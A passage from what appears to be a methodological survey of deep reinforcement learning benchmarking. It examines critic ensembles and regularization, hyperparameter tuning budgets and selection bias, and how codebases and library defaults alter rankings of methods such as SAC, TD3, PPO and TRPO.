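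Wu, Chen and colleagues also raised SAC and TQC to an update-to-data (UTD) ratio of 5. AQE still did better than both, except on Humanoid, where TQC scored somewhat higher.

### Can regularization replace extra critics?

DroQ keeps REDQ's UTD of 20 but replaces its ten critics with two that use dropout and layer normalization. Dropout randomly switches off a few of a network's units on each pass, so one network's estimates vary slightly between passes, much as estimates vary between the members of an ensemble. The target uses the lower of the two critics' estimates.

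A comparison of DroQ and REDQ used five runs each on four robots. Their learning curves were nearly identical on Walker2d and Ant, while DroQ did better on Hopper and REDQ did slightly better on Humanoid. DroQ had about a fifth as many critic weights as REDQ and ran more than twice as fast.

The same paper also ran REDQ with two, three and five critics. REDQ with two critics has almost the same number of weights as DroQ, but it did clearly worse on Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. DroQ did somewhat better even than REDQ with five critics and ran about 1.4 times as fast. Removing either dropout or layer normalization from DroQ significantly lowered returns on Ant and Humanoid, and a single critic with dropout did worse than two. Regularization, which keeps a network from fitting noise, can therefore provide much of the benefit of a large ensemble, although these results do not support using a single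 critic.

### Does a larger critic help?

Kuznetsov and colleagues compared TQC with SAC on five robots, with ten runs per method, and TQC had the higher average return on all five. On Walker2d, it averaged about 7,030 against SAC's 5,760. TQC's critics are much larger than SAC's, so the researchers tested how much of the gain came from size by changing SAC into TQC one step at a time on Humanoid and Walker2d, with four runs per version.

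Enlarging SAC's critics from two layers of 256 units to three layers of 512 gave some improvement on Walker2d but did not reliably help. Predicting a distribution of returns improved results on both Walker2d and Humanoid, especially Humanoid. Increasing the number of critics from two to five also improved both, although the gains leveled off at about three. TQC's advantage therefore comes partly from training more critics, and larger networks alone don't explain it.

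In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion about size. Their method, BRO, combines much larger, strongly regularized critics with optimistic exploration, which favors actions that might turn out to be good. It significantly outperformed leading model-based and model-free methods across 40 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and two other benchmarks. They argue that although progress in learning from less data has usually come from new algorithms, larger networks can also bring substantial gains.

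The two findings are compatible if large critics help only when they are regularized enough, since SAC's enlarged critics were not. It is uncertain how much a large, regularized critic would help on the Gymnasium robots, because BRO's tasks do not include them and its exploration method also affects its results. For a fair test, a researcher whose new method has such a critic should give SAC the same one. Widening SAC's layers without the regularization would probably understate what SAC can do.

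### Ensembles that set their own caution

TQC and AQE need a different setting on some robots, and recent work tries to learn that setting during training. Werge and colleagues' method, AEA (adaptive ensemble aggregation), replaces the estimate inside the target with

$$
\mu(s',a') + \bar\kappa\,\bar\delta(s',a'),
$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the target critics and $\bar\delta$ is the average gap between pairs of them. A negative $\bar\kappa$ makes the target more cautious when the critics disagree. The algorithm moves $\bar\kappa$ by a fixed amount at each update, in a direction set by whether the targets are too high or too low for most of the batch, judged against the critics' current estimates. The actor has a separate coefficient, learned in a similar way. In training, the target's coefficient usually became negative, while the actor's stayed near zero or rose above it. Both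 varied considerably between tasks, as the hand-picked settings for TQC and AQE do.

Werge and colleagues compared AEA with REDQ on 14 tasks, giving both methods ten critics, a UTD of 20 and 300,000 steps, with ten runs each. AEA had the higher average on eight of nine DeepMind Control tasks but on only two of the five MuJoCo robots:

| Task | AEA | REDQ | SAC with ten critics |
|---|---|---|---|
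| Ant | 4,744 ± 260 | 4,828 ± 398 | 1 ± 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,661 ± 395 | 8,678 ± 813 | 5,425 ± 191 |
| Hopper | 3,555 ± 32 | 3,415 ± 153 | 2,063 ± 1,034 |
| Humanoid | 5,376 ± 87 | 5,404 ± 61 | 5,341 ± 124 |
| Walker2d | 4,652 ± 267 | 4,749 ± 170 | 1,035 ± 830 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over runs. AEA's lead on HalfCheetah is about 1.5 standard deviations, large enough to detect with ten runs per method. REDQ's lead on Ant is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would take about 250 runs per method to detect.

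Werge and colleagues argue that AEA should beat REDQ because its target averages over the whole ensemble, which makes it less noisy as the ensemble grows, whereas REDQ's target always depends on two critics. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the extra noise can be useful. A version of REDQ that averages over every possible pair of critics, which removes the randomness of drawing one pair, did much worse than ordinary REDQ on Ant. They suggest that the randomness might reduce early overfitting or improve exploration.

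### Equal critics, equal weights or equal time?

**Equal N** can be badly unfair to the baseline. The ten-critic SAC in the table above has as many critics as REDQ and the same UTD, yet it learned nothing on Ant. SAC takes the lowest estimate, which is mildly cautious with two critics and extremely cautious with ten. A baseline with more critics therefore needs a new rule for combining them, but using REDQ's rule of taking the lowest of a random pair would turn SAC into REDQ. Werge and colleagues found that SAC was competitive in its usual form, with two critics and a UTD of 1. Equal N is most informative when the methods differ only in how they combine the critics, as AEA and REDQ do.

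Under **equal weights**, each method can keep its own number of critics. On Ant, two SAC critics with layers of about 637 units have as many weights as REDQ's ten with layers of 256. This comparison shows whether extra weights are better used for more critics or for wider ones. Judging by what happened when Kuznetsov and colleagues enlarged SAC's critics, the answer depends on regularization. Matching weights also doesn't account for the update-to-data (UTD) ratio, so DroQ and SAC look almost identical even though DroQ makes 20 times as many critic updates per environment step.

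**Equal wall-clock time** counts both network size and updates, and it is often what matters to a user. Wall-clock time does not rise in proportion to the number of weights, because a graphics card processes large networks efficiently. On Walker2d, Kuznetsov and colleagues measured 32.4 seconds per thousand environment steps for TQC and 9.5 for SAC, so TQC took 3.4 times as long with about 19 times as many critic weights. In the nine hours that TQC takes to train for a million steps, SAC could train for 3.4 million. The extra steps would narrow TQC's lead early on, but probably not at the end, because Kuznetsov and colleagues trained for five million steps and the curves had flattened by then.

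Matching by training time can also reverse a ranking. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues, 2022) ran every method on the same models of graphics card and processor and tuned each one separately for every task. The paper's own method computes how a change in each action would affect the simulated motion. On a humanoid driven by 152 simulated muscles, it reached PPO's level of reward with 382 times fewer steps than PPO and 170 times fewer than SAC. Its training time was 17 times shorter than PPO's and 30 times shorter than SAC's. SAC therefore ranked ahead of PPO by steps but behind it by training time. The experiment used the paper's own simulator, which runs on a graphics card. A slower simulator would add more time to PPO's training than to SAC's, because PPO takes more steps. A ranking by time thus holds only for a particular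 combination of hardware, simulator and code.

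## How much tuning should each algorithm get, and may it be redone for each environment?

Researchers have to decide how many configurations to try for each method and whether to choose a new one for each environment. These choices can change the ranking. Unequal or very small tuning budgets can put the wrong method first. Tuning for each environment raises every method's score, but some far more than others. AQE's average lead over REDQ, for example, halved when AQE had to use one configuration for all five environments.

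### How researchers search for a configuration

Grid search tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter, so the number of runs multiplies with each hyperparameter added. Trying three values for each of seven SAC hyperparameters takes 2,187 runs, as Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) point out in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*. Many researchers therefore tune two or three hyperparameters and leave the rest at their defaults, but the untuned ones can matter. Eimer and colleagues varied a hyperparameter of DQN, PPO or SAC in 126 cases, with five seeds per setting, and the worst value came within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 cases.

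Random search draws a value for every hyperparameter from a range and repeats this for as many trials as the compute budget allows. It tests more values of each hyperparameter than a grid of the same size. For example, with 27 trials and three hyperparameters, it tests 27 learning rates instead of three. This helps when a few hyperparameters determine the result. Eimer and colleagues found that one or two usually dominated on each task, but these differed between tasks.

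The chance that at least one of $n$ random configurations falls in the best 5% of the search range is $1 - 0.95^n$. That is 40% for 10 configurations, 72% for 25 and 92% for 50, however many hyperparameters there are. But the best 5% of a badly chosen range may still perform poorly, and the researcher has to identify the good configuration from noisy runs.

Bayesian methods use the results so far to choose the next trial. The tree-structured Parzen estimator, for example, favors values that are more common among the better trials than among the worse ones. Other tools, such as the evolutionary method DEHB, save computation by giving many configurations a short run and continuing only the most promising. This works if early scores predict final ones, as they mostly did in the PPO experiments by Eimer and colleagues. Stopping trials early could mislead a search that includes high update-to-data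 ratios, because SAC's value estimates can diverge late in training. Population-based methods train a group of agents at once and change their hyperparameters during training, so they can produce a schedule instead of one fixed setting.

Eimer and colleagues compared these tools with published settings for PPO on three simulated robots and for IDAAC, a method for Procgen games, on three of those games. IDAAC's published settings had taken 810 tuning runs. With 64 runs, DEHB had an average rank of 1.0 in both groups, against 1.3 for the published settings and about 3 for random search. Three tasks per group are too few to establish that DEHB beats hand tuning, but on Procgen it at least matched the published settings with less than a twelfth of the tuning runs.

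### How unequal tuning favors one method

A new method can look better than a baseline because its inventors tuned it and left the baseline at its defaults. Copying the baseline's scores from an earlier paper has a similar effect. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed dataset and does not act in the simulator during training. Papers in this field typically quote earlier baseline scores, although research groups tune to very different extents. A new method tuned with 200 trials may then be compared with a baseline that another group tuned with ten.

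Using the same search range for both methods can still favor one of them. In the invented example of methods A and B, A did best at a learning rate of 3e-4 and B at 1e-4. If the lowest learning rate in the grid had been 3e-4, B's best score would have been 4,000 instead of 5,200, and A would have won by 1,000 points.

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) describe a way to check whether hyperparameter search ranges are wide enough. They measure the share of trials with at least one hyperparameter within 5% of the edge of its range, both among the best tenth of trials and among all trials. If the share is clearly higher among the best trials, a range is probably too narrow. In their own searches, the two shares differed by a median of only 0.1 percentage points, but for one method, CQL, the share was 4.8 points higher among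 the best trials.

Equal numbers of trials can also favor the simpler method. Fifty random trials cover a space of two hyperparameters much more densely than a space of ten. The chance that at least one trial lands in the best 5% of configurations is the same, but with ten hyperparameters that 5% may include configurations much worse than the best one. Giving the more complex method extra trials would correct this, but it would also hide that the method needs more tuning.

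### Why the best configuration looks better than it is

Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good configurations with three runs each, and the standard deviation between runs is 1,000 points, as it was for TD3 on Ant. Each three-run average then has a standard error of $1{,}000/\sqrt{3} \approx 577$ points. The highest of the ten averages is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the winning configuration looks about 890 points better than it is.

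For $k$ equally good configurations with $n$ runs each, the expected excess is

$$
\text{excess} = c_k \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},
$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $c_k$ is the expected highest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the excess in points for $\sigma = 1{,}000$.

| Configurations tried | 3 runs each | 10 runs each | 30 runs each |
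|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 490 | 270 | 150 |
| 10 | 890 | 490 | 280 |
| 50 | 1,300 | 710 | 410 |

This excess is large enough to make one of two identical methods look better. If a researcher tries ten configurations of a new method but only one of an identical baseline, with three runs per configuration, all eleven averages come from the same distribution. The new method therefore has the highest average in ten of eleven comparisons, or 91%, and its average lead is 890 points, including the comparisons it loses. If the researcher tries ten configurations of both, each method wins half the time, although both reported scores are still too high.

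The formula gives an upper limit on the excess, because real configurations differ in quality and the search often selects one that is truly better. Some excess still remains, since the search ends with a choice among several good configurations whose true scores may be close together.

To avoid inflating the score, the researcher should rerun the chosen configuration on fresh seeds and average only those runs. Patterson and colleagues recommend this rerun in their guide to experimental design. Luck in the tuning runs may still lead to the wrong choice, but it cannot raise the reported average. In the example above, with three tuning runs and ten new ones, pooling all 13 would leave the score about 205 points too high.

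Eimer and colleagues measured how far scores fall on new seeds. They tuned PPO on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and SAC on Pendulum, which has a single pole. Each tuning tool had a budget of ten full training runs. The scores below are returns with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Task and tool | Seeds per configuration | Score on tuning seeds | Score on new seeds |
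|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on Acrobot, DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| PPO on Acrobot, random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| PPO on Acrobot, random search | 3 | 88 | 99 |
| SAC on Pendulum, PB2 (population-based) | 1 | 78 | 841 |
| SAC on Pendulum, PB2 (population-based) | 3 | 133 | 171 |
| SAC on Pendulum, random search | 3 | 151 | 159 |

A paper that reported its own method on the tuning seeds and its baselines on new seeds could show a large improvement where none exists. For random search, tuning with three seeds per configuration removed most of the gap between scores on tuning seeds and on new seeds. It did not help DEHB on Acrobot, where DEHB scored 381 on new seeds with three seeds per configuration and 465 with five. Eimer and colleagues conclude that more than three tuning seeds generally make the search harder, but random search did about as well with ten seeds as with three on both tasks, so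 this may depend on the tuning method.

Rerunning the chosen configuration on fresh seeds removes the upward bias from tuning in the reported score, but the researcher may still have missed the method's best configuration. Patterson and colleagues call this the main statistical difficulty in competitive comparisons, because the maximum of a noisy function is hard to estimate. The problem is worse for methods with unstable runs, because their good configurations are harder to recognize.

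### Measuring how much tuning a method needs

Two methods can reach the same score on fresh seeds although one works at almost any setting and the other at only one. Adkins and colleagues proposed measuring this difference by comparing a method's score under per-environment tuning with its score under a shared configuration. Write $x_{h,m}$ for the average score of configuration $h$ on task $m$, rescaled so that tasks are comparable, and suppose that there are $M$ tasks. Then:

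$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Peak} &= \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \max_h x_{h,m} \\
\text{Shared} &= \max_h \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} x_{h,m} \\
\text{Sensitivity} &= \text{Peak} - \text{Shared} \\
\text{Transfer} &= \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} x_{g(m),\,m} \\
B(n) &= \mathbb{E}_{|S|=n}\Big[\max_{h \in S} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} x_{h,m}\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

A method's peak score is its average score when the researcher picks the best configuration separately for each task. Its shared score is its average score with the one configuration that does best over all tasks. Its sensitivity is the peak score minus the shared score. Researchers often divide this difference by the peak score, because the difference is small for a method that scores badly on every task.

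For each task $m$, the transfer score is the score on $m$ of the configuration $g(m)$ that has the highest average score on the other tasks. The budget curve $B(n)$ is the expected score of the best shared configuration among $n$ randomly chosen ones, and it shows how quickly the score improves as more configurations are tried.

Suppose that three configurations of one method have these rescaled scores:

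| Configuration | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.67 |

The peak is the average of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.87. Configuration 2 is the best shared configuration. It scores 0.70, so sensitivity is the difference of 0.17, or 19% of the peak. Transfer is only 0.60. Configuration 3 looks best when Hopper is left out, but it scores 0.3 on Hopper. The budget curve rises from 0.63 with one random configuration to 0.69 with two and 0.70 with all three.

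Noise makes every method look more sensitive to its hyperparameters than it is. The peak score uses the best configuration on each task, chosen from averages of only a few runs. The shared score uses one configuration for all tasks, chosen by its average over them, so noise inflates it less. If ten equally good configurations each get three runs on each of five robots, with the same spread on every robot, the peak score is on average 0.89 standard deviations too high and the shared score 0.40 too high. The measured sensitivity is the difference, 0.49 standard deviations, when the true value is zero.

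The normalization variants of PPO that Adkins and colleagues studied performed better, but by this measure they were also more sensitive to their hyperparameters. They could also increase the number of hyperparameters that need careful tuning.

### A search over SAC's critic designs

*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, November 2026) applied all of these measures to SAC. It changed how SAC's critic learns, kept the policy's objective fixed, and compared six variants with SAC and PPO on 14 tasks, seven of which have continuous actions. Each method got about 64 configurations per task, with three to five runs per configuration, for roughly 27,000 runs in total.

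The best variant, SAC-λ-R, changes the critic's target. Standard SAC uses one observed reward and then the critic's own estimate. SAC-λ-R stores segments of 32 to 256 consecutive steps and uses a weighted mixture of shorter and longer sums of observed rewards. This target is biased because an older policy chose the stored actions and the variant doesn't correct for that.

On the continuous tasks, SAC-λ-R had the highest peak, and its sensitivity was 13.8% of that peak, compared with 17.5% for SAC and 37.9% for PPO. It kept about 75% of its peak on a task left out of tuning, while PPO lost more than half. It also led at every number of tuning configurations on the budget curve. On the discrete tasks, no variant clearly improved on SAC.

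Two other variants learn how much better an action is than average, rather than the action's full value. Kleuker and colleagues found that this did not make SAC less dependent on its hyperparameters.

The search range limits what can be concluded from these numbers. Kleuker and colleagues centered it on a configuration they had tuned for SAC and did no prior tuning of any variant. This makes the comparison conservative because it gives the baseline an advantage. They warn that a wider range would lower every score and that a range centered elsewhere could change the ranking. Some variants also have extra hyperparameters, so 64 configurations cover their range more thinly. PPO, which the study includes only as a reference point, may have been at a disadvantage because its 37.9% was measured around settings chosen for another algorithm.

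The peaks also come from the same runs that were used to choose the best configurations. If all 64 configurations of a method were equally good, picking the one with the highest average over three runs would overstate the method's performance on a task by about 1.35 standard deviations between runs. This bias is similar for methods whose runs vary by similar amounts, so it probably does not explain SAC-λ-R's lead. It could account for part of the difference in sensitivity, because a method with less stable runs would have a more overstated peak and therefore a larger gap.

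The result also does not isolate the effect of the new target, because SAC-λ-R trained on batches of 1,024 to 4,096 transitions, compared with 64 to 2,048 for SAC, and had its own update schedule. Kleuker and colleagues therefore credit the combination of changes. Their six robots, which include the five standard ones, run in Brax, a different physics engine from MuJoCo, so the ranking may not carry over to the Gymnasium versions.

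### Does one configuration for all tasks give steadier rankings?

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) tested how reliably algorithms can be ranked using a configuration shared across environments. Their paper, *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, is the conference version of the cross-environment benchmark. To combine tasks, the benchmark replaces each score with the share of all runs on that task, across all methods and configurations, that scored lower.

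The researchers ran four algorithms on six small control tasks, running every configuration in a large grid 250 times per task, and treated the resulting ranking as the true one. They then drew small samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers. With per-environment tuning and three runs per configuration, the ranking was wrong in 7% to 54% of the simulated papers, depending on the task. With 30 runs, it was still wrong in up to 22%. The tasks were easy and the four algorithms quite different, so closely related methods such as SAC and TD3 may be harder to rank.

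When each algorithm used one configuration across all six tasks, three runs per configuration were enough to find the correct overall order of the algorithms in all 10,000 simulated papers. This took about 1,760 hours of processor time, including 250 final runs per task, compared with about 2,210 hours for per-environment tuning with ten runs. Pooling the tasks gives each configuration 18 runs instead of three, so a configuration is less likely to be chosen because of lucky runs.

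The shared configuration ranked the methods reliably on their average over the six tasks, but the rankings on individual tasks still varied between simulated papers. Three tuning runs under either procedure would not reliably show which method is best on Humanoid.

Tuning on a few tasks and testing on the rest worked badly when Patterson and colleagues tried it. They chose two of six tasks at random for tuning and allowed 100 runs per configuration. The ranking of the algorithms varied far more between simulated papers than when all six tasks were used for tuning with only three runs each. On Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing, configurations chosen on other tasks sometimes did worse than random actions. Reserving two of the five standard MuJoCo robots for tuning would probably carry a similar risk, though it would prevent tuning to the test tasks.

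The same paper used the procedure to settle whether the type of exploration noise matters for deterministic policies. DDPG originally explored with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, in which successive values are similar, so the robot pushes in one direction for a while. TD3 and later methods use independent Gaussian noise at each step. Researchers had said that the choice made no difference, but without careful evidence.

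Patterson and colleagues tried 36 configurations of DDPG with three runs on each of 28 DeepMind Control tasks, then ran the chosen configuration 30 more times per task. They found no meaningful difference in average performance between the two kinds of noise, even at the extremes of the confidence intervals. So a comparison of DDPG with TD3 probably does not need to use the same type of noise for both, although the amount of noise may still matter.

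### What large searches in offline learning show

The largest published tuning experiment of this kind is in offline reinforcement learning. Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, including data from MuJoCo robots. They ran about 200 trials for nearly every pair of algorithm and dataset, using random search and the tree-structured Parzen estimator.

Tuning changed the order of the algorithms. Omi and colleagues first ran the original implementations with the settings their inventors recommended, or with those for the most similar dataset. On the 49 datasets the two comparisons shared, BCQ, which keeps the policy close to actions in the data, ranked above IQL, which avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the data. After tuning, IQL ranked above BCQ. This held for both the IQM and the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from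 the policy that produced the data.

The number of trials needed depends on whether the aim is a good score or a reliable ranking. On the continuous-control datasets, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials. The ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle and kept moving towards the 200-trial ranking. Several leading methods had similar scores, so small late gains could reorder them. Omi and colleagues call 25 to 50 trials a practical compromise. With random search, that many trials gives a 72% to 92% chance of trying at least one configuration in the best 5%.

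In their data, the spread between configurations exceeded the spread between seeds in 92% of 731 algorithm–dataset pairs. Running 20 seeds of a default configuration therefore usually leaves the larger source of uncertainty unmeasured. Among the best quarter of configurations, however, the two spreads were about equal, so trying more of them mostly increases the chance that the winner was lucky.

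To limit this effect, Omi and colleagues scored each algorithm by the average of its best quarter of trials instead of its single best trial. The resulting ranking agreed closely with one from separate runs with new seeds, with a Kendall's τ of 0.94 by IQM and 0.83 by optimality gap, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

SAC and TD3 may need more tuning trials than these offline methods. Offline runs all learn from the same data, but an online run collects its own, and an unlucky start can ruin the rest of the run. This makes good configurations harder to recognize, so 25 trials with one run each would be a weak test on Hopper or Humanoid.

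#### The environment steps that tuning uses

Tuning an offline method usually requires running its policies in the simulator, even though the method is supposed to learn without doing so. Jackson and colleagues note that many papers report final scores after extensive tuning of this kind without stating how much. Omi and colleagues do report that they tested each policy for 100 episodes. At that rate, 25 trials use 2,500 episodes, or up to 2.5 million steps on a robot with a 1,000-step limit, while an online method often trains on one million.

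Jackson and colleagues also object that some papers propose a different hyperparameter range for each dataset, which amounts to proposing a different method for each. They define an offline method as an algorithm with a fixed range for every hyperparameter, and treat the number of test episodes as part of the result.

To do this, they train 20 policies with random configurations and draw eight. An automatic procedure tests these eight one episode at a time, giving more episodes to promising policies. After each episode, the graph shows the true average return of the policy the procedure currently ranks best. A method needs little tuning if its curve starts high, and has high peak performance if the curve ends high.

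No method was consistently best across the nine datasets. IQL was best for at least one number of test episodes on four datasets, and ReBRAC, which builds on TD3, was on five. On one Hopper dataset, using more test episodes temporarily led to a worse choice of policy. Some ReBRAC policies there had a lower average return than others but occasionally had an episode with a very high return, and one such episode could cause a mediocre policy to be chosen. This is the selection bias described earlier, but it comes from choosing on the basis of episodes instead of runs.

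### Should researchers tune again for each environment?

Per-environment tuning is right for someone who has one robot, a fast simulator and time to search. It shows what a method can reach when its settings fit the task, and the best settings differ between tasks. In the offline study, the three most influential hyperparameters accounted for 54% to 78% of the measured influence in continuous control, but they often differed between datasets. A shared configuration can therefore make a capable method look weak because one setting, such as the learning rate, works well on four robots and badly on the fifth.

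The case for a shared configuration is that most users will not repeat the search for each environment, and results from per-environment tuning don't show how much performance they would lose. For example, the early version of SAC in the TD3 results table used a different reward scale on some robots, while the later version learns its temperature. The benefit of learning the temperature would be visible under a shared configuration, but it would seem small if a researcher could find a good reward scale for each robot.

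A shared score still somewhat overestimates how well a method will do on new tasks, because the configuration was chosen using results from every test task. The score on a task left out of tuning is closer to what a new user would get. In the invented example, the shared configuration scored 0.70 and the transferred ones 0.60. Researchers who have run their configurations on all five robots can report the peak, shared and transfer scores from the same search runs. Only the chosen configurations need further runs with fresh seeds.

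A new user's results also depend on who chose the defaults. Omi and colleagues built new defaults for six offline methods by taking the best tenth of trials on each of many environments and using the median value of each hyperparameter. On 25 environments left out of this calculation, the IQM was 0.47 with a standard code library's defaults, 0.70 with the new defaults, and 0.93 with full tuning on each environment. The new defaults therefore gave about half the benefit of full tuning without any trials on the new task. A method can thus lose an as-released comparison because of poor defaults that its developers could fix.

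The length of the tuning runs matters as well. Researchers usually tune over the full training length that they report. In Atari experiments, for example, they may run each configuration for 200 million frames, the same length at which they report results. In *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025) examine this practice for agents that should keep learning indefinitely. They tested DQN and SAC on several tasks, some of which change over time. All the algorithms did equally well when tuned over the agent's whole lifetime, but newer methods designed for continual learning did better than the standard ones when tuning covered only a fraction of it.

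Hyperparameters tuned on short runs may carry over to longer training better on the standard MuJoCo tasks than on tasks that change during training. But on Atari the best hyperparameters mostly did not carry over, and an update-to-data ratio (UTD) that looks best after 100,000 steps can cause divergence later. Researchers could test for this on MuJoCo by tuning on the first 100,000 steps and reporting returns at one million.

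## When do code, simulator version or evaluation rules decide the ranking?

Two research groups can give every method the same tuning budget and still publish opposite rankings. They may use different implementations of the same algorithm, run different tasks named after the same robot, or score the same runs differently. Code matters most when the methods are similar. For example, PPO's lead over TRPO came largely from implementation details. Changing the simulator can reverse even a large lead.

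### Three codebases for one algorithm

Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO and three of DDPG with the same network sizes and, as far as the code allowed, the same hyperparameters. The table shows average returns after two million environment steps, with the standard error over five runs.

| Algorithm and codebase | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
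| TRPO, rllab | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 1,632 ± 459 | 4,198 ± 606 |
| DDPG, rllab++ | 593 ± 155 | 2,771 ± 535 |
| DDPG, rllab | 749 ± 271 | 1,573 ± 385 |

On HalfCheetah, the original TRPO code scores 1,734 points higher than the Baselines version. That is about six standard errors of the difference, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The Baselines version has the highest TRPO score on Hopper, so it is not simply broken.

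The choice of code also decides whether TRPO or DDPG ranks higher on HalfCheetah. DDPG does 20 times better than TRPO when both come from Baselines, but TRPO is slightly ahead when its original code is compared with rllab's DDPG.

Some of these gaps come from settings that the user cannot change. For example, the rllab version of TRPO estimates values with a linear function because it has no neural network option for value estimation. Henderson and colleagues advise researchers to check that a reimplemented baseline matches the original code's results before using it in comparisons. This check catches reimplementations that perform worse than the original code, but it doesn't detect whether the original code itself performs poorly.

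### Why PPO beat TRPO

PPO was introduced as a simpler and better successor to TRPO. Both methods learn from data collected by the current policy. Because that data is reliable only for judging similar policies, both limit how much the policy can change in each round of training.

TRPO sets an explicit limit on the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the old policy and the new one. PPO has no such constraint. It uses the ratio $\rho$ of the new policy's probability for an action to the old policy's, and maximizes the average of

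$$
\min\big[\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big],
$$

where $A$ is the advantage, or how much better the action is than the policy's average. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective offers no further gain for making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before. Many researchers credited this clipping for PPO's higher scores.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues tested that explanation in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020). They found nine additions in the OpenAI Baselines version of PPO that the PPO paper barely describes or omits, and that the TRPO baselines lacked. The additions include dividing rewards by a running estimate of their spread, rescaling observations, using a special weight initialization, and lowering the learning rate during training on some tasks. Any policy gradient method of this kind could use them.

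"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" tested all 16 combinations of four additions to PPO's code on Humanoid and Walker2d, with five seeds and a search over learning rates for each combination. Reward scaling, orthogonal initial weights and a learning rate that falls during training each had a significant effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest scores.

The main experiment tested each of the two update rules with and without the additions. Each average return comes from at least 80 trained agents, and the 95% intervals extend at most about 140 points either side.

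| Update rule | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between the top and bottom rows, where PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When neither method has the code additions, PPO trails by 56 points on Walker2d and leads by 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. When both have them, PPO leads by 242 on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper but trails by 224 on Humanoid. Giving TRPO the additions removes about half of PPO's lead on Walker2d and nine-tenths on Hopper, and puts TRPO ahead on Humanoid.

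The comparison with additions somewhat favors TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of additions and added a schedule for its KL limit, while PPO kept the standard Baselines set. The Humanoid scores also come from robots that fall early. At 5 points a step for staying upright, a return of 1,030 corresponds to roughly 200 of a possible 1,000 steps.

Engstrom and colleagues also removed the clipping from PPO and searched over the additions again. This version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, higher on all three tasks than PPO with clipping but no additions. It matched full PPO on Humanoid but scored 425 points lower on Walker2d, so clipping may still help there.

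Clipping only weakly limits how far the policy moves, because the new policy equals the old one at the first gradient step of each round. Every ratio is then 1 and the clipped objective has the same slope as the unclipped one, so clipping can't keep that step from being too large. In the experiments, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit. The additions also affected how far the policy moved. On Humanoid, the KL divergence between successive policies kept rising in PPO without them, while in full PPO it peaked halfway through training and then fell.

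### Are today's implementations interchangeable?

Researchers now mostly take baselines from maintained libraries, which should reduce such accidents. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal et al., 2025) tested five PPO implementations with the original hyperparameters on 56 Atari games. Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI Baselines exceeded human scores in half of cases, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in fewer than 15%. Even the first three differed significantly from one another on nine games.

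*How Stable are Baselines* (Janssens, 2025), a master's thesis from Leiden University, compares the PPO, TD3 and SAC implementations in Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL on eight MuJoCo tasks. Each implementation ran with the hyperparameters from the algorithm's original paper and with each of the three libraries' defaults. Each setting had five seeds of three million steps, for a total of 1,440 runs.

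When all three libraries used the same configuration, the algorithms' ranking mostly stayed the same, with exceptions mainly on Swimmer and Walker2d. When each library used its own defaults, the ranking arguably changed in half of the experiments. These proportions are rough because Janssens judged the rankings from plots of five runs.

Default settings explain much of this. For TD3, Stable-Baselines3 uses hidden layers of 400 and 300 units and starts updating after 100 environment steps, while CleanRL and TorchRL use two layers of 256 units and wait for 25,000 steps. Stable-Baselines3 also adds no exploration noise to TD3 unless the user requests it, so comparing TD3 with SAC at this library's defaults puts TD3 at a disadvantage. For SAC, CleanRL sets the critics' learning rate to 0.001, compared with 0.0003 in the other two libraries.

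Some differences survive even when a researcher copies every hyperparameter:

- **Update timing.** TorchRL collects 1,000 steps and then makes 1,000 updates, while Stable-Baselines3 alternates single steps and updates. Both have a UTD of 1.
- **Step counting.** When TD3 or SAC runs on several copies of a robot, Stable-Baselines3 counts every copy's step towards the total and CleanRL does not. With four copies, CleanRL's "one million steps" means four million transitions.
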